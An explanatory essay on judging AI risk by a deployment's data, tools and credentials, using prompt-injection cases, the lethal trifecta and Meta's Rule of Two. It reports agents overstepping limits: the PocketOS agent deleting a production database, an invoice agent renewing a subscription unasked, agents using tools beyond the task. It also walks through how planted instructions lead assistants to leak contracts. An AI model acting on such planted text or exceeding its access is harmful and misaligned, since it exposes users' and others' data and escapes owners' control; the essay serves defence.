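# Assessing AI risk by what a model is connected to, as well as by what it can do

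## Why the same model can carry different risk in different products

An AI model is a trained program that takes in text, and often images, and produces text. Most people use one through a product. Companies build the same model into a chat window, an office suite that reads staff mail, or an assistant that pays invoices, and each product gives it different data to read and different tasks. To judge a product's risk, an assessor asks what could go wrong, how often, and who would be harmed.

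Developers usually start a risk assessment with model capability, meaning what the model can do on tests, regardless of the product it later goes into. An assessor can also start with the product's integration footprint, meaning everything the product connects the model to: data stores, tools, credentials, routes by which data can leave, and users.

### One flaw, two products

Suppose a model's only flaw is that it sometimes follows instructions it finds in a document, even when the user only wanted a summary. A supplier exploits this by hiding a few lines in a price list that instruct any AI system opening the file to recommend the supplier and send it the company's recent contracts.

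An employee pastes the price list into a plain chat window and asks how it compares with two rivals. The model recommends the supplier. This bad answer could cost the company money, but only if someone acts on it, and that person can also read the price list. The request for contracts fails because there are no contracts in the chat and the model has no way to send them.

A colleague receives the same file as an email attachment and uses an assistant that can read the mailbox and send messages. The model and its flaw are the same, but this time the assistant finds the contracts and emails them out, which does harm whether or not anyone believes its summary.

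OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes a similar pair of cases. In one, planted text leads an AI researching apartments to recommend a poor listing. In the other, an agent asked to answer a user's overnight email ends up sharing the user's bank statements. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) makes the general point that an attack with limited impact on a tightly isolated agent could lead to data theft from one with broad access to files and stored credentials.

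Most of the subject's terms apply to this example. The hidden lines are a prompt injection, which is text in content the model reads that makes it follow someone else's instructions. "Search the mailbox" and "send a message" are tools, which are functions the model can call to read, compute or change something outside itself. The ready-made link between the assistant and the mail system is a connector. To use it, the assistant needs a credential: a password, key or token that proves to the mail server that the assistant may open this account. A model that chooses and carries out actions through tools is an agent, although the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that the word has no settled definition. The software that joins the model to its instructions and tools is called a harness.

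Training can make a model less vulnerable to prompt injection. But *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives a reason to doubt that developers will ever eliminate the flaw. In SQL injection, an attacker enters a database command into a web form. Engineers solved that problem by making the database treat commands and data differently. A language model has no such division. It receives one stream of text and predicts what comes next, so a line in a job applicant's CV that demands an interview arrives in the same form as the recruiter's own instructions. If some attacks will always get through, the risk depends greatly on what each one can affect.

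### How often, how far, and to whom

Risk in this sense has three parts: how often a failure occurs, what the failure can reach, and whom it affects.

Suppose a chat window and a mailbox assistant use the same model, and each handles 2,000 outside documents a week. If one document in 1,000 carries hidden instructions and the model follows half of those it meets, each product fails about once a week. Each failure produces a slanted comparison in the chat window but a leak of contracts in the mailbox assistant. A test of the model alone would give the same figure, one half, for both products and would not measure this difference in harm.

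OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) provides two useful terms for describing reach. An agent's reachable surface is the data and systems it can get to, the actions it can take and the destinations it can contact. Its blast radius is the harm still possible with enforced controls in place. The guide's example is an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. Requiring a person to approve every outgoing reply shrinks the blast radius, but the agent has still read the sensitive records, and the approval step does not block any other permitted path by which they might leave.

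The same machine can affect different people depending on where it is used. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, imagine one humanoid robot in two workplaces. In a care home it works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so its designers must limit the force it can apply. In a factory the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the most important control may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they come near. An AI assistant connected to the mailbox can likewise affect the clients and job applicants whose letters are in it, though they never chose to use one.

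A product's risk depends partly on the model's training, which affects how readily it follows instructions planted in text it reads and how well it finishes long tasks. The risk also depends on the deployment's data, tools, credentials, approval steps and users. Whoever configures the product can change all of these without changing the model.

Moving an agent from one chat program to another can change its risk. According to OpenAI's security overview of its workspace agents, an agent running in ChatGPT can use the connection of the person asking, where the app supports it. In Slack, the same agent generally uses a shared connection or one that its builder set up, because Slack cannot pause to authenticate each person who uses the agent. With a shared connection, the agent may well be able to open files that the person asking could not.

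How often attacks succeed depends on how readily the model follows a given kind of malicious instruction, and on how many such instructions the product lets reach it, by what route, and through which filters. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports low failure rates for attacks made directly through chat and higher rates for those that came through tools and outside content.

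Failures can also occur without an attacker. In another of OpenAI's examples, an agent that processes invoices notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that the work can continue. The vendor and amount may be within the agent's limits, but nobody authorised it to sign a contract. The model was ready to improvise, and the deployment gave it the ability to pay.

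Multiplying separate scores for the three parts can mislead, because the parts are not independent. A new connector widens what a failure can reach, and it also brings in more text from strangers, which makes failures more frequent. An attacker with a choice of targets will presumably pick the mailbox with something worth stealing in it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, object to multiplying capability, autonomy and access on similar grounds. Their subject is human extinction rather than leaked contracts, but their objection also applies here, because multiplying the factors into a single number hides the differences between the ways harm comes about.

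### Older ideas about borrowed authority

Computer scientists knew long before language models that a program's permissions can make it dangerous. The classic remedy is least privilege, the rule that a program gets only the access its task needs. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists it among eight design principles and gives its main purpose as limiting the damage from an accident or error. The rule does not depend on the program being reliable, so it suits a component that nobody knows how to make fully reliable.

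Saltzer (1973), in *The "Principle of Least Privilege" and Multics*, an informal memo about an early time-sharing system, credited the principle to David J. Edwards of the US National Security Agency. Saltzer had not yet found a case in which it seriously conflicted with the purpose of the system. That is harder to say of AI agents, which appeal to users because they can take on loosely described jobs. An instruction such as "Review my email and do whatever is needed" does not make clear what access the task needs. Current security advice still recommends the principle. Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job* calls it "least agency", which means granting the narrowest capability that still completes the task.

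An even closer precedent for the mailbox assistant is a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes one at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Anyone running the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. Staff had also given the compiler special permission to write files in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One user learned the billing file's name and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the bills.

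Hardy then asks which part was wrong, which is surprisingly hard to pin down. The code that wrote debugging output to whatever file the user named had been correct until somebody added the permission. The compiler then became a "confused deputy", acting on authority from both the user and the company with no way to mark which one it was using for a given file.

An assistant with access to a folder of contracts has the same structural problem as Hardy's compiler with access to the billing file. Hardy's problem could be cured by giving the compiler a separate, explicit token for each file, which both named the file and granted the right to write to it. But David C argues that a language model is "inherently confusable" and that no equivalent cure exists for the model itself. An assessor should therefore take the impact of an injection to be the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct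 access to the model's tools. That is very little for the chat window, but for the mailbox assistant it includes everything the assistant can read and send.

In 2022, the term "prompt injection" mostly referred to users typing hostile instructions into a system themselves. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) were the first to study instructions planted in material that an application would later retrieve, which meant the attacker needed no access to the system. They demonstrated such attacks on Microsoft's Bing chat, code-completion tools, and test applications they built around GPT-4. They also outlined, as a possibility, the mailbox case, in which an assistant reads an email containing instructions, gathers personal data and sends it off.

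A model with few connections to other systems, such as one in a chat window, still carries some risk. For example, a search assistant that can't send anything can still give a distorted summary of what it found, in a confident tone, to someone who trusts it.

In *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) divide an agent's life into creation, deployment, operation and maintenance. They write that at deployment "the same policy acquires a different risk profile once capability is bound to authority", where "policy" means the agent's learned way of choosing its next action. This division separates the stage at which a failure appears from the stages that made it possible. Suppose an agent follows instructions planted in a text and leaks contracts by email. The leak happens during operation, but the tendency to follow planted text dates from creation and the permission to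 send mail from deployment. An investigator who looks only at the moment of the leak will miss two chances to prevent it. Chen and colleagues offer the framework as a way of organising other people's findings. Assessors can use it to decide where to look, but it doesn't measure how much risk each stage contributes.

### Testing the model or assessing the deployment

Capability testing happens once per model, usually before release. Testers give the model tasks and experts try to break it to find out whether it could, for example, help a novice produce a known biological weapon or automate a cyberattack. Company policies then base safeguards on the results. McDermid and colleagues call this "upstream" safety.

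"Downstream" safety comes from traditional engineering and starts with a hazard in a particular setting, such as a syringe pump delivering the wrong dose. The engineer works back to the faults that could cause it and adds controls. In many industries the work ends in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for one use in one environment. Applied to AI, this approach requires a new assessment for every deployment.

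The best argument for assessing each product separately is that a component on its own doesn't contain the information needed to judge its risk. McDermid and colleagues give the example of a flat electric motor for cars. A manufacturer might fit one to each wheel, or one to the rear axle and one to each front wheel, or use them only at the back. Certifying the motor for every possible arrangement is harder than analysing one actual car. A language model can be built into products in many more ways than a motor can be fitted to cars.

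Narayanan and Kapoor make a parallel argument about deliberate misuse in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). A phishing email can be an ordinary email with a link to a malicious page. The model that writes the email has no access to the page, so it could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. This argument is strongest for a model without tools, since an agent that can open the link has some of the missing context. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that it applies less strongly to prompt injection. The compiler example, in which a correct program became a hazard because someone gave it a permission, is better support for the mailbox case.

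Some harms need no connections, which is a reason to test the model itself. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that some output, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material, is harmful however it is used. Dangerous knowledge is more contested. They argued that a would-be bioterrorist's hard problems are in the laboratory and that the information is available elsewhere. But if a model could help substantially with the laboratory work, it could do so through text alone, and a list of its connections would not reveal the risk.

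When thousands of products share one model, they also share its flaws, so repairing the model helps all of them, including those whose owners never assess risk. O'Keefe (2024) replied to Narayanan and Kapoor along these lines in *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, arguing that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its context, and that blanket statements ruling out either are unhelpful.

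The most serious problem with assessing only a model's connections is that the assessor has to assume the product's boundaries will hold. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside partners running cybersecurity tests had found incidents in which model activity went beyond the test's intended limits. It attributed these to how the tests were configured and controlled, combined with the models' growing capabilities. Some such tests deliberately lower the safeguards, so the incidents are weak evidence about ordinary products, but they show how assessments of connections and capabilities depend on each other. A list of connections describes what an agent can reach only if the agent cannot make new ones, which depends partly on the model.

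## Listing what an assistant can read, change and contact

To judge the mailbox assistant by its connections, an assessor first has to list them. OpenAI's enterprise guide recommends that a company keep an inventory of its agents, including those still being trialled. Each entry names the person responsible for the agent, its business purpose, the systems and data it can reach, and the actions it can take. If the entry also lists the outside destinations the agent can contact, it describes the agent's reachable surface.

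The list should include the assistant's purpose, because it is hard to judge an assistant's access without knowing what the assistant is for. For example, permission to send payments is ordinary for an agent that pays invoices but alarming for one that books meeting rooms.

### Five questions about one agent

OpenAI offers five questions for assessing a deployment, and its customer-case agent is a good example to apply them to. The guide gives few details about the agent, so suppose a furniture retailer runs it with four tools. One opens customer cases, one looks up past orders, one fetches web pages (for manufacturers' assembly instructions), and one sends a reply once a clerk has approved it.

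The assessor starts by listing what the agent can read or change, and what actions it can cause. The case system contains names, addresses and complaints. Listing it as a single entry would be too broad, because one login may let the agent search cases, edit them, message customers and administer the whole service. OpenAI treats these actions as different risks, so the assessor should list each one separately.

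The next step is to list the systems, credentials, data and outside destinations the agent can reach. If the login for past orders also opens the supplier accounts, those accounts belong on the list even if nobody meant the agent to use them. The agent's reach also depends on where its harness runs. On a clerk's laptop, the agent may be able to read local files and run commands.

OpenAI then asks which outcomes would be irreversible, costly, regulated or hard to notice afterwards. The clerk can throw away a bad draft, but nobody can recall a customer's address once it has left the company. An assessor who looks only at what the agent can alter would miss this risk, because sending the address out changes no record inside the company.

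The next items on the list are the low-trust inputs that can influence the agent's plan or its choice of tools. Anyone who can open a case can write text that the retailer's agent will read, and so can the owner of any web page it fetches. Staff can also give it bad instructions. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies, describes a hypothetical agent that installs security updates. A malicious employee outside the IT team asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to.

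The last question is what independent boundary limits the damage if the agent is mistaken or manipulated. OpenAI wants the assessor to find the most consequential action the agent can complete before someone else has to decide. The retailer would probably name the clerk who approves each reply as that boundary, but the clerk never sees the agent's requests for web pages.

Google's *Agent Risk Self Assessment* has seven yes-or-no questions, mostly about safeguards. They cover whether the agent has its own narrow credentials, a log, human oversight, a model trained to resist attacks, policy limits on its tools, screening of inputs and outputs, and a record of testing against prompt injection. The answers could be the same for a calendar bot and an agent that pays suppliers, although only the second can spend the company's money. The form is more useful to a company that already has an inventory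 of what each agent can read, change and contact.

OpenAI's questions have no scale and no rule for when to stop looking, so two careful assessors could produce different lists for the same agent. The guide also gives no evidence on how complete such lists are in practice.

### Sorting tools by what they do

Four tools can be listed without sorting them into categories, but some agents have hundreds. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026), of the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, sorted the largest collection of agent tools assembled up to that point. The tools were published for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to other software. An MCP server is a small program that offers one or more tools to any agent that connects to it.

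Stein searched GitHub, where programmers share code, and Smithery, a registry of MCP servers, and found 73,338 candidates. Stein then removed duplicates, projects that no GitHub user had starred and entries that were not working servers. This left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools, all created between November 2024 and February 2026.

The scheme sorts tools by their direct effect. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent. It also separates narrow-purpose tools, which work in one constrained environment, from general-purpose tools, which open up an unconstrained one such as the web. These are some of Stein's examples:

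| | Perception | Reasoning | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow purpose | Search Ticketmaster for tickets | Work through biomedical questions | Send cryptocurrency through Coinbase |
| General purpose | Search the internet | Check any website for accessibility | Operate a computer by mouse click |

A tool in the bottom right corner adds the most to what an agent can do, because the agent can use it for tasks its designers never listed.

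Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, assigned the labels. Fourteen people with graduate degrees in machine learning each labelled 100 tools, and they agreed with the model 81% of the time on whether a tool was for perception, reasoning or action. Six experts agreed with it 72% of the time on whether a tool's purpose was narrow or general, so the boundary between those two categories is less clear.

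Stein estimated the stakes by matching each tool to an occupation in O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database. O\*NET scores occupations from 0 to 100, based on workers' answers about how much their decisions affect other people or their employer's money and reputation. Stein classed tools for occupations scoring above 75 as high stakes, and those between 50 and 75 as medium. This works for a survey of a whole market but is a poor guide to a single deployment, because it rates the occupation rather than what the tool does. Stein found medical tools that process images but none that authorise prescriptions, though both would support the same high-stakes profession. A file editor counts as medium stakes whether the file is a shopping list or the settings of a live payment system.

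Stein estimated use by counting downloads from two large registries of software packages. Action tools rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Among tools from registered companies, their share rose from 21% to 71%. General-purpose tools rose from 41% to 50% of downloads, mostly because developers were installing tools that control a browser or a computer. Action tools make up a smaller share of the published collection, at 36%, while perception tools make up about half.

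Most of this activity is in software development, which accounts for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads. The number of public servers that can make payments is small, but it grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

A download, however, shows only that somebody installed a server, and the agent may never have used it. Stein could match only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers to download figures. The counts also leave out private tools, remote servers, and the ready-made connectors inside products such as Claude's chat app, which are presumably how most office workers use these tools. Stein warns that the data may mostly show what developers are trying out.

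Stein also counts each installation of a server as one use of every tool on it. If a developer installs a server for its search function and it also has twelve tools that write data, all twelve add to the action total. This would be a bad way to measure behaviour, but it is less bad for measuring reach, because the agent can call all twelve.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzes a sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through the company's public programming interface. Claude classified the calls. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. When the researchers checked the labels, they found that Claude often reported human involvement where there was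 none, so the true level of oversight is probably lower.

The two studies are compatible. Most actions are things like file edits, which someone can usually undo. But 0.8% of the sample is about 8,000 calls, and a rate per call can be misleading for a single agent. An agent that reads 99 messages and then sends one has an irreversible rate of only 1%, even though it did something irreversible. Anthropic's figure measures how often agents took irreversible actions, not how many agents could have. Some of the calls may have been tests, since Anthropic usually cannot see whether a trade or a data transfer took place.

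An assessor who uses Stein's categories should keep in mind that a "read-only" tool, which doesn't change the pages it reads, can still leak data. The retailer's tool for fetching web pages counts as a perception tool because it reads data. But to read a page, it must send a request to somebody else's server, and the address in that request can carry data.

### What inventories leave out

An assessor is most likely to miss access that nobody deliberately gave the agent. A program that starts on a company server usually inherits whatever the server makes available, which may include passwords and keys, internal network connections and the right to run commands. Security engineers call this ambient authority. An agent inherits it too, but it does not appear on a list of approved tools.

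Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, gives the example of a coding agent that needs a shell, a tool for typing commands to the operating system, to run tests. Providing the shell is reasonable, but if the same environment holds keys to the company's cloud storage, any command the agent runs can use them.

Goel, who works at Microsoft, also ran a small experiment. The agent used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and had five tools, which let it read files, write files, run shell commands, make web requests and start a pipeline. Goel ran each of four scenarios ten times without protection and ten times with a simple fix. In the scenario with secrets in the environment, the agent exposed them in all ten unprotected runs. After Goel cleaned the environment, the agent exposed none and still finished its task every time.

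Ten runs is very few. If the true failure rate were 10%, all ten would still be clean about a third of the time. The sample size matters less than usual here, because the agent can't read a key that isn't there. Another scenario used a filter to remove planted instructions from files, and unsafe behaviour fell only from 90% of runs to 50%. These were artificial tasks with a single model, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to real products.

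In a third scenario, the task required only reading and writing files, yet the agent used the shell in 40% of unprotected runs. Limiting the agent to approved tools stopped this, but the share of runs in which it completed the task fell from 70% to 60%. An assessor therefore can't leave a powerful tool off the list just because the task doesn't require it.

An agent can also gain access indirectly, by starting a process that has permissions the agent lacks. Software teams use automated pipelines to test and release code, and these often run with production credentials. Goel points out that an agent in a sandbox (an isolated environment with few permissions) may still be able to trigger such a pipeline, and so do things it couldn't do directly. The inventory therefore needs to include the processes that the agent's tools can start.

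Credentials can permit more than their owners realize. In April 2026 a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 in the programming tool Cursor deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, in nine seconds. According to heise online's *AI agent deletes data*, the agent used a stored token that PocketOS had created to add and remove web domains at its hosting provider, Railway. The token also gave permission to delete stored data. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, said that Railway gave no warning of this and that the company would never have kept the token if it had known.

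The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in its register of AI incidents, reports a 30-hour outage. PocketOS had to use a three-month-old backup, although Railway later restored the lost data, according to Particle.news' *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups*.

The inventory should list everything Railway would do for anyone who presented this token. Describing it only by its purpose, "manages web domains", would leave out whatever else it allowed. Finding out everything a token allows takes some work, and its owner may not know.

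An assessor can learn almost nothing about what a general-purpose tool can reach from its name. Stein notes that ChatGPT can get into a user's Google Drive through a dedicated Drive tool, a browser tool with the user's login, or a code tool with the right token. Drive can therefore be within reach even without a Drive connector. For a browser or a shell, the assessor has to list the accounts it is logged in to, the files the machine can access and the network addresses it can contact. OpenAI warns that a shell with unrestricted internet access can bypass controls placed higher up. For example, a rule that the email tool may write only to colleagues achieves little if the agent can send the same data with a shell command.

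Inventories also go out of date. A connector that can only read today may be able to write after its next update. OpenAI recommends blocking the new action until its owner has reviewed it, but this depends on somebody noticing the change. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to systems that use MCP, notes that the protocol gives the software on the agent's side no way to verify that a tool is unchanged since the user first authorised it.

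The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe a hypothetical company that gives a procurement agent wide access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews its permissions only at launch. Over time, other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in its workflow and gains the agent's power to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because every action runs under the agent's own identity. Reviewing permissions only at launch is a common mistake. OpenAI's checklist calls for a new assessment whenever an agent gets new tools, data or autonomy, or runs in a new place.

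Keeping up with new tools will probably get harder as AI speeds up their development. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 6% of new MCP servers in January 2025 and 62% in February 2026. Stein also expects counting public tools to stop being useful if agents start building their own as needed. A company's private inventory would have the same problem.

### The lethal trifecta

Even a complete and current list can mislead an assessor who considers each item separately. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Simon Willison (2025), the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", identifies three properties that are dangerous together: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. The mailbox assistant that leaked the contracts had all three, since it could read the contracts, read the supplier's price list, and send email.

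Connecting an assistant to several tools can create a risk even when no single tool is at fault. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) describes a product manager who connects an agent to a data warehouse, two project trackers, email and a customer support system. Product managers normally use all of these, but once they are connected, an attacker who plants an instruction in any one of them can draw data out of all the others. MCP makes such connections easy, and the person making them may not know that a support ticket and a sales database now affect each other's security.

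Willison similarly says that MCP users combine tools from different sources, and that many tools that can access private data also bring in text from strangers. An email tool does both, since anyone who knows the address can write to the assistant. A single tool can have all three properties. For example, GitHub's official MCP server could read public reports that anyone may file, access private code, and publish changes that others could see.

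The outbound path is the property people most often overlook, because it can take so many forms. Willison counts any tool that can make a web request, including one that loads an image, and even a link the user might click.

The furniture retailer's agent shows how this changes an assessment:

| Tool | Opens private data | Brings in outsiders' text | Can send data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open customer cases | Yes | Yes, customers write them | No |
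| Look up past orders | Yes | Possibly, in delivery notes | No |
| Fetch web pages | No | Yes | Yes, in the address it requests |
| Send a reply | No | No | Only after a clerk approves |

The agent as a whole has all three properties, even though each line looks acceptable by itself. The retailer has put a person in charge of the one tool that obviously sends information, but the page-fetching tool can send it out too. A customer could file a case with hidden instructions, and the agent could then send another customer's address to a website without drafting a reply. For this reason, OpenAI recommends testing capabilities in combination as well as individually.

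Willison doesn't trust filters to solve the problem. Vendors advertise products that catch 95% of attacks, but he calls that a failing grade in web security, where an attacker can keep trying until something gets through. Vendors have mostly fixed leaks of this kind in their own products by closing the outbound path. That doesn't help people who assemble their own tools, and Willison advises them to avoid the combination altogether.

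The trifecta tests only for data theft, so an agent that can delete files on a stranger's instructions could still pass it.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widens the test. Until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within one session:

- it processes untrustworthy input;
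- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change things outside itself or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not run without supervision, either from a person who approves its actions or from some other reliable check. Meta uses "new session" to mean that the model starts with a fresh context window, which is the text it can use while it works.

The name comes partly from a rule for programmers working on Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. The Chromium Projects' *The Rule of Two* tells them to combine no more than two of three things: a programming language that makes memory errors easy, input from untrusted sources, and running outside a sandbox. Both rules are meant to keep a single flaw from causing a disaster.

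Meta's main example, Email-Bot, is another mailbox assistant. It receives a spam message that contains instructions to forward private mail. Meta gives three ways to block the attack. Email-Bot could read only messages from trusted senders, such as close friends. It could work without any sensitive data, for example in a test environment. Or it could send mail only to trusted recipients or only after a person has checked the draft.

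Some of these options are better than others for someone who wants help with email. A mail assistant with no access to real mail is useful mainly to its developers. Limiting the assistant to mail from a list of trusted senders is better, but a friend can forward a stranger's message or lose control of an account. Restricting what goes out keeps most of the product's features, though it sometimes interrupts the user.

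Meta applies the rule to three more hypothetical agents. One is a travel assistant that searches the web and can access the user's private details, so Meta limits its actions. A person must confirm every booking or payment, and the assistant may open only web addresses returned by a trusted source, not ones it composes itself. The limit on addresses would also help the furniture retailer, because it would stop the agent from putting customer data into an address.

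A research assistant has to read arbitrary websites and fill in forms on them. Meta keeps private data from it by running the browser in a sandbox without the user's saved logins. Meta makes an exception for the user's initial request, and that could matter a great deal. If someone pastes a confidential plan into the request, the assistant has private data while it reads those websites and fills in their forms.

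The last agent writes and runs code on a company's internal systems. It needs sensitive access and the ability to change things, and Meta wants it to work quickly with few human checks. Meta therefore keeps out untrusted input by filtering everything the agent reads by author, with a review process for material the filter wrongly blocks. This may be the hardest of the designs to maintain, because programmers routinely consult public bug reports and documentation written by strangers.

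An agent may also move from one pair of properties to another during a session. Meta's example is an agent that first browses the internet, then permanently loses the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Any planted instructions are still in its context window, but the agent can no longer send data out. By Meta's definition, the agent would also have to lose the ability to change those internal systems, or it would have all three properties.

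Similarly, starting a new session doesn't protect an agent from harmful text in its old notes if it loads those notes into the new context window. The failures that OpenAI's guide lists for testing include poisoned memory, which is harmful text that an agent saves during one task and reads again during another.

Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the rule because it covers changes as well as leaks, and judged it the best practical advice available while defences remain unreliable. Willison soon objected, however, that Meta's diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe", including untrusted input with the power to change things, which can do harm even when the agent has no private data. Willison also recognised that an exception for that pair would spoil the rule's simplicity.

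Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that sensitive access includes access to any system that matters to the user's security, not only private ones. An agent without such access can write and communicate freely, but only where a mistake has no critical consequences for the user, such as in a tight sandbox. Meta also changed the label on the diagram from "safe" to "lower risk".

The reply answers part of Willison's objection. An assessor can't claim an agent has no sensitive access just because it has no private data. Every system the agent can write to must also be unimportant, and PocketOS shows how easily an owner can be wrong about that. But the objection still holds for people other than the user, because Ayzenberg's definition concerns harm to the user. Meta's own research assistant, for example, fills in forms on other people's websites. If someone hijacked it, it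 could post abuse or submit false reports there without endangering the user's data.

Meta says that satisfying the rule is not enough on its own, and presents it as a supplement to least privilege. A user may approve a warning without reading it. The rule also does not deal with spam, excessive privileges, or an agent's false statements and mistakes. An agent with sensitive access and the power to make changes, but no untrusted input, satisfies the rule and could still wipe a database with no attacker involved, as the PocketOS agent did.

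Some of the agents people most want do not fit the rule. Meta mentions background processes, where stopping to ask a person would be disruptive or ineffective. It hopes other AI systems will eventually be able to supervise such agents, but for now it prefers conventional software controls and human approval.

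## Checking access that crosses product boundaries

The furniture retailer chose its agent's four tools one at a time. Many office workers instead get an assistant that can search their mail, files, chats and calendar from the start. On 22 April, Google's *Introducing Workspace Intelligence, with admin controls* (2026) announced such a system, which lets Gemini, Google's assistant, draw on Gmail, Chat, Calendar and Drive together. Google turns it on by default for most Workspace plans, according to Thurrott's *Google Workspace Intelligence Now Provides Deeper Context for Gemini Features*.

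When each product had its own search box, workers had to connect emails, spreadsheets and meetings themselves. This was a nuisance, but it also slowed anyone trying to collect everything the company knew about one subject.

Google argues that pooling saves people from wasting time hunting for information and pasting it into prompts. In its main example, a worker asks for a status update on a project. Gemini finds the meeting transcripts, recent chats and project tracker, then writes a draft with links to its sources. The guide is sales material and doesn't measure the time saved, but some of the benefit is obvious. Google's *Control Workspace Intelligence for generative AI features* notes that Gemini may be unable to schedule events from other Workspace products if an administrator turns off Calendar as a source. Google recommends leaving every source on.

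Turning a source off may also leave some access in place. With Drive off, Gemini no longer searches it for background material. But Google says users can still ask about a file they link to or have open, so Drive stays on the inventory.

### From consent to answer

An outside assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude needs consent before it can reach data in another company's product. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026) describes how an administrator makes a connector available, perhaps only to some groups. Each user then usually signs in to the connected service and approves a list of permissions, such as reading files. Anthropic's connector for Microsoft 365 needs approval from a Microsoft administrator before anyone in the company can use it. Microsoft's Copilot doesn't need a connector to Microsoft's own products, because the data is already there.

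One approval can cover actions that don't exist yet. When an administrator selects both read and write actions for an app, OpenAI preselects a setting that enables any actions added later. Its enterprise guide advises reviewing new actions before enabling them, so an administrator who follows that advice has to change the setting.

When a user consents to a connection, the connector receives a token. Most of these connectors use OAuth, a standard that lets one service act inside another without learning the user's password. ChatGPT stores a long-lived token and uses it to obtain short-lived ones when needed. Anthropic's connector exchanges the user's first token for a second one that works on Microsoft Graph, the interface programs use to reach Microsoft 365 data. Access tokens typically last 60 to 90 minutes and renew automatically.

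OpenAI keeps tokens out of the text the model reads, which makes it harder for a prompt injection to extract them. However, a hijacked assistant can still misuse a token it can't see by calling the tool that holds it, much as Tymshare's compiler used its own permission, which the user lacked, to overwrite the billing file.

A token can also weaken a company's existing checks. Many companies allow access to files only from approved computers. In Anthropic's tests, Microsoft's sign-in system checked the device on which the user had most recently connected Claude to Microsoft 365, not the one they were currently using. An employee could apparently connect on a company laptop and then continue on an unapproved computer at home. Rules about location don't work either, because every request comes from Anthropic's servers.

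Some assistants next use a search index. Microsoft builds one for each company from the text files in SharePoint, its file-sharing service. The index represents passages as lists of numbers, called vectors, which are similar for passages with similar meanings. A search for an email praising a vendor can then find one that says "amazed". Administrators can exclude individual sites but can't turn the index off.

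ChatGPT's ordinary connectors fetch material on request and keep no long-term index, while its "sync" connectors copy material into an index in advance. When an administrator sets up the sync for a whole company, OpenAI also copies the list of who may open each file and refreshes it hourly. If a manager removes someone from a folder, the copied list may be wrong until the next refresh.

When the user asks a question, the system searches and discards anything that person isn't allowed to open. Microsoft calls this "security trimming". The system then sends the remaining passages to the model with the question. Google's system searches several sources at once and looks further if the first search finds too little.

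A model's answer doesn't necessarily keep the permissions of the files it draws on. If a Claude user shares a chat, Anthropic hides the retrieved material from other readers but shows them Claude's answer, which may summarise that material. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT may use information from an app in web searches and, if the user has memory on, may save it in memory. An assessor should therefore check where answers can go as well as who can open the files.

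### What inherited permissions leave open

All four companies promise, in similar words, that the assistant sees only what the user may see. This protection is real because ordinary software does the filtering before the model receives anything, so a prompt can't make the model open a forbidden file. Microsoft adds that the same limit contains a prompt injection, because an attacker can reach only what the user can. The limit protects less when the user has broad access. A finance director can probably open most of what a thief would want, while a new clerk may have access to very little.

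The promise also depends on the permissions being right. Microsoft's *Assess and Remediate Data Oversharing for Copilot Readiness* calls overshared data the largest data security risk in deploying Copilot. In its example, someone has shared a SharePoint site containing sensitive personnel documents with "Everyone except external users". The mistake could go unnoticed for years when people had to browse to the site, but with Copilot the documents appear as soon as an employee asks a question that matches them.

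Microsoft says other causes include folders whose permissions don't match those of the site that contains them. Petri's *Copilot Didn’t Overshare Your Data. Your Permissions Did* cites an estimate by Concentric AI that 16% of business-critical data in an average company's Microsoft 365 account is overshared. Concentric AI sells data protection, so it has an interest in a high figure, but even 4% would be a lot of files.

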